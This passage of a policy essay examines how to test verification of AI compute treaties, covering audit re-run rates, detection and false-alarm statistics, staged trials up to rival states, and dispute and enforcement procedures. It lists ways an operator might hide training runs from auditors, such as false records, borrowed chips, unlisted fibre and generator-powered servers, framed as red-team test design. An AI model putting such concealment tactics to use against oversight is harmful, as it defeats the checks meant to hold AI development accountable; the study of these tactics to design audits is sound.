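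This deadline determines how many records the auditor must re-run each day. Suppose the operator hides its 60,000-chip run under false records, and re-running a false record exposes it one time in ten. If the auditor re-runs 10 records a day, weighted by chip-hours, it needs 50 days for a 95% chance of catching the operator, and by then the model is finished. At 50 records a day, it needs only 10 days, which leaves two weeks to investigate and respond.

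### What a clean result from the red team proves

The IAEA can set a single target that combines size, probability and time, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. An AI trial should report its results in the same form, for example as a 90% chance of detecting 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP within 24 days. A detection rate means little by itself, because almost any instrument can detect a large enough violation.

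The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on what the operator could gain. Suppose the operator gains 10 if it gets away with a violation and loses 30 if it is caught. It then expects to lose by cheating when the detection probability exceeds 25%. If a government thinks the model would give it a decisive advantage, worth 100 on the same scale, the threshold rises to 77%. A trial cannot measure these values, but it seems sensible to demand a higher detection probability for a treaty between rivals than for a company that faces fines.

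Suppose a red team hides training runs 60 times and the auditor catches every one. An auditor that missed 5% of such attempts would have only a 4.6% chance of a perfect score (0.95⁶⁰), so the result puts the miss rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. One miss in 60 would raise that limit to nearly 8%. To get it below 1%, the auditor would need to catch about 300 attempts in a row.

These figures apply only to independent attempts like the ones the red team made. If the team used ten methods six times each and the audit caught every attempt, the miss rate for any one method could still be as high as 39%. A real operator would choose the method that worked best, and could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment. The table therefore requires 60 attempts with *each* main method. Even then, the result does not cover methods that nobody on the red team thought of.

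In Kimpson's test with a current sensor, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. If the episodes were independent, that would put the miss rate below 1.6%. But all the recordings came from one chip, and some episodes were part of the same run, so there were fewer independent attempts than episodes. The results are strong evidence about that chip and the disguises tested, but much weaker evidence about a different site.

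A red team could usefully start from the IAEA's list of ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, such as tampering with seals and cameras, falsifying accounts, obstructing inspectors, replacing missing items with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. A data centre operator could similarly fill empty server slots with broken chips, or borrow working ones from a neighbouring site for the day of the count. It could also hide work in the idle time that every data centre has, much as a state might hide a loss within a nuclear plant's measurement errors.

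### False alarms across many sites

Suppose an audit checks 100 sites every day and wrongly reports a violation in 1 check out of 10,000. It would make 36,500 checks a year and raise three or four false alarms. If a real violation occurred once in ten years, investigators would deal with about 36 false alarms for every true one. They would soon expect every alarm to have an innocent explanation, which would help an operator who was cheating.

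Error rates that seem low in a research paper can be far too high for daily use. The site-wide power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated wrongly flags 1% of five-minute samples when no large training run is under way. That would mean about three false flags a day at each site and more than 100,000 a year at 100 sites, so the auditor would have to combine many samples before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues also used simulated data to set the detector's threshold, and note that auditors at a real site would need to set it from measurements.

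The detector in Kimpson's single-chip test raises an alarm only if three out of five consecutive readings look suspicious. Kimpson reports both the number of alarms per hour and the share of time the detector spends in alarm. A trial should report both, because one alarm that lasts a week may disrupt a site more than several that clear within a minute.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 checks during honest operation without a false alarm. At one check a day, a single site would need 82 years. Checking 1,000 racks separately each day would reach that number in a month, but the checks would not be independent, because one software update could set off alarms on every rack. The trial should therefore record the cause of each alarm as well as the number of alarms, and governments should expect new causes to appear as more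 sites join.

### Secrets, slowdown and a second team

To test for leaks, the operator could plant secrets in its records, such as a random number in a customer's message or an unusual layer in a model. A separate red team would then play a dishonest auditor and try to recover them. Baker and colleagues note that one bit is far less than the terabytes needed to carry away a large model, but that even kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. The parties should therefore decide how small a secret they want to protect. As with hidden training, if the team fails to recover the planted secrets, that is evidence only about the methods it tried.

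Slowdown is easier to measure because the operator can run the same jobs with and without the equipment. The trial should also count jobs that fail because a tap weakened a signal, and repairs that take longer because a technician has to wait for an inspector.

A second team could repeat the trial's analysis, its fieldwork or both. To test whether different experts interpret the evidence the same way, it could analyse the same evidence without seeing the first team's verdicts. To test whether the design works without its inventors' involvement, it could build the equipment from the published design and use it on another operator's cluster.

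An audit is harder to repeat when the evidence is secret. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and an outsider could not repeat the analysis from a published summary of such evidence. The operator would have to give a second team the same access as the first.

### From one rack to trials between rival states

Trial audits could grow in steps, like the larger trials that IFP proposes, from one rack to a production cluster and then a whole site. In a final stage, modelled on the 1988 nuclear experiment, rival states would test the equipment on each other.

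A rack is the best place for attacks that might break something, and a red team can try hundreds of them. Seventy-two chips running at H100 speed would take about 110 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, so the team would have to test smaller violations, such as hiding work on four of the chips. Results from re-running records should carry over fairly well to larger sites, because they depend on the share of false records, but results from tracing cables will not. The trial should stop if the red team forges even one record or signed report, if a planted secret escapes, or if honest work keeps failing re-runs for no known reason.

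The next stage is a trial of several months on a production cluster of a few thousand chips that serves real customers. The equipment has to keep working through software updates, repairs and busy hours, so this trial gives the first useful figures for false alarms and slowdown. Five thousand H100s can do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for the red team to stage a full-sized violation of a 10²⁵ cap. The equipment is not ready for a whole site if it raises more alarms than the investigators can resolve, or slows customers' work by more than the agreed amount.

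At a whole site, auditors also have to count the chips, trace the power and network cables, and account for all the computing. The red team should hide equipment as well as jobs. It might lay an unlisted fibre, run a row of servers from a generator, or use a room missing from the building plans. If an operator has ten equal sites, each can have only a tenth of the total margin for unexplained work. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, each site's share would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The equipment should not go on to the next stage if an honest operator cannot keep unexplained work at a site within that share, or if the auditors miss hidden servers that could do that much work.

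In mutual trials, each state would install equipment at a site in the other's territory. Each side's intelligence agencies would try to defeat the other's equipment and to extract secrets with their own. This is the first stage in which the parties actually distrust each other, and it tests whether a government will let foreign inspectors open a locked door. A treaty should not rely on the results if either state refuses to let the other dismantle samples of the equipment, or if the two sides cannot agree on the cause of a staged violation. Both states would probably hold back their best attacks, so a trial in which no attack succeeds would be weaker evidence of security than it appears.

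None of these stages tests the search for undeclared sites. Two states could test it by each hiding a few thousand chips in their own territory for the other to find, but they might refuse because a successful search would reveal how good the searcher's intelligence gathering is.

Trial results also go out of date. When a site installs a new generation of chips, the equipment should be tested on the rack again. Retesting can take less time than the first round, since the red team can start with the attacks it already knows.

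### Settling a disputed finding

An auditor can have good evidence of a discrepancy and still be wrong about its cause. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator may be honest, because chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results in memory. From the totals alone, an auditor could not tell the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a hidden job. Re-running part of the training with the declared code and counting every operation would show whether repeated calculations explain the gap.

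Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding.

1. The auditor asks the operator for an explanation.
2. It investigates the suspicious site, job or staff more closely, for example by re-running more records.
3. It uses more intrusive methods. Tests may release more detail, and the operator's own staff inspect the material before any outsider does.
4. It demands that some or all of the clusters stop while the investigation continues.
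5. The enforcing governments impose part of the penalty, so that an operator cannot build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones.

Pausing a site with 100,000 H100s would cost $4.8 million a day in computing alone, at the price of $2 an hour per chip that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. The auditor therefore has good reason to start with questions rather than a pause.

The steps also need deadlines, or a cheating operator could keep answering questions until its model was finished. If the auditor finds the 60,000-chip run on day 10 and has to act by day 24, it might allow two days for an explanation, five for further re-runs and seven for a closer inspection. An operator that missed a deadline would breach the procedure, whatever the auditor found.

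The parties can rule out some excuses in advance. For instance, an operator might blame a mismatch on a random memory error. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about thirty such errors per billion hours of device operation. Even if each AI chip contained a hundred such devices, a job that took eight chips one minute would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of an error. If three of 300 re-runs failed, the cause would almost certainly be something else.

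A standing commission could handle these cases. Krass (1985), whom Baker and colleagues quote, recommended a permanent body of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations in arms control. A commission on AI would need access to the sealed room, a neutral laboratory to repeat disputed tests, and a rule for when its members disagree.

Trials can test the procedure for investigating alarms as well as the equipment. The organisers could mix real violations with staged accidents, such as a wrong software version or a failed disk, without telling the investigators which is which. The trial would measure how often the investigators found the true cause and how long they took. A system that detects everything but takes three months to explain an alarm would fail on timeliness.

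### When nobody acts on the evidence

A correct finding does not guarantee a response. A regulator may not want to confront a company it depends on, and a government may ignore a rival's violation to protect a trade deal. Better instruments do not solve this problem, because it arises after they have detected the violation.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, raises a similar objection about states. Under the plan, the United States and China could each destroy much of the other's computing power, but would lose their own by doing so. The critique argues that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disagreements before they reach that point. In one of the plan's examples, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new training method. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are meant to produce settlements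 that do not depend only on which side is stronger.

A contributor to Plan A replies in the comments that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. The contributor adds that even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. The critic answers that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of dangerous AI might be a disagreement among experts.

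That contrast is less of a problem for an audit than for a judgement about whether a training method is dangerous. Some audit findings, such as a record with the wrong hash, are fairly clear evidence of a specific breach, while others, such as an unusual power reading, are ambiguous. Governments could agree beforehand that clear findings have fixed consequences, such as a pause at the site, and leave ambiguous ones to the commission. They could still refuse to carry out the agreement, but they would have to do so openly.

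Evidence can also be useful without collective enforcement. Baker and colleagues list reciprocal non-compliance, sanctions and export controls among the possible responses, and a state can take any of these alone. A government that learns in time that its rival is cheating can at least stop restraining its own companies so that it isn't the only party complying, although this may also end the agreement. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already make enforcement feasible within a single country.

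These replies narrow the objection to cases where every party that could respond prefers not to. A trial could show how likely that is by giving real officials a staged finding and a deadline. If they kept asking for more evidence until the deadline passed, more accurate equipment would make little difference.

### Waiting for proof or relying on several imperfect checks

The case for waiting is that a weak audit can be worse than none. A government that trusts a false assurance may hold back while its rival moves ahead, and a false accusation could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. Poorly tested equipment could also leak the operator's secrets.

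Waiting has risks too. If each of the four stages took a year, starting at the beginning of 2027, they would finish at the end of 2030. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their companies' AI research by 2028. If they are roughly right, proven equipment could arrive after the period when governments most wanted it. IFP also warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

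Several weak checks can be fairly strong together if they are independent. If three such methods each have a 40% chance of detecting a violation, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. But an operator that controls the logs, chooses which staff the auditor interviews and runs the power supply might defeat all three with one plan. The red team should therefore attack the methods together, as well as one at a time.

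Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three methods raises one false alarm in every 10,000 checks, 100 sites will have about 11 a year, compared with three or four for a single method. Requiring two methods to agree would almost eliminate false alarms if their errors were unrelated, but it would also cut the detection probability from 78% to 35%. It would be better to let one alarm trigger questions and extra re-runs, and to require a second kind of evidence before anyone stops a cluster.

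On balance, the case for starting with imperfect checks is stronger, provided that governments limit how much they rely on them. Chip counts, whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites in the meantime. IFP expects those agencies to play a large role if governments make a deal before the equipment is ready. Together, these checks could support commitments that a government can reverse within weeks, such as a temporary limit on the largest training runs. They are not reliable enough to justify a state dismantling its own chips because a rival has passed an audit.
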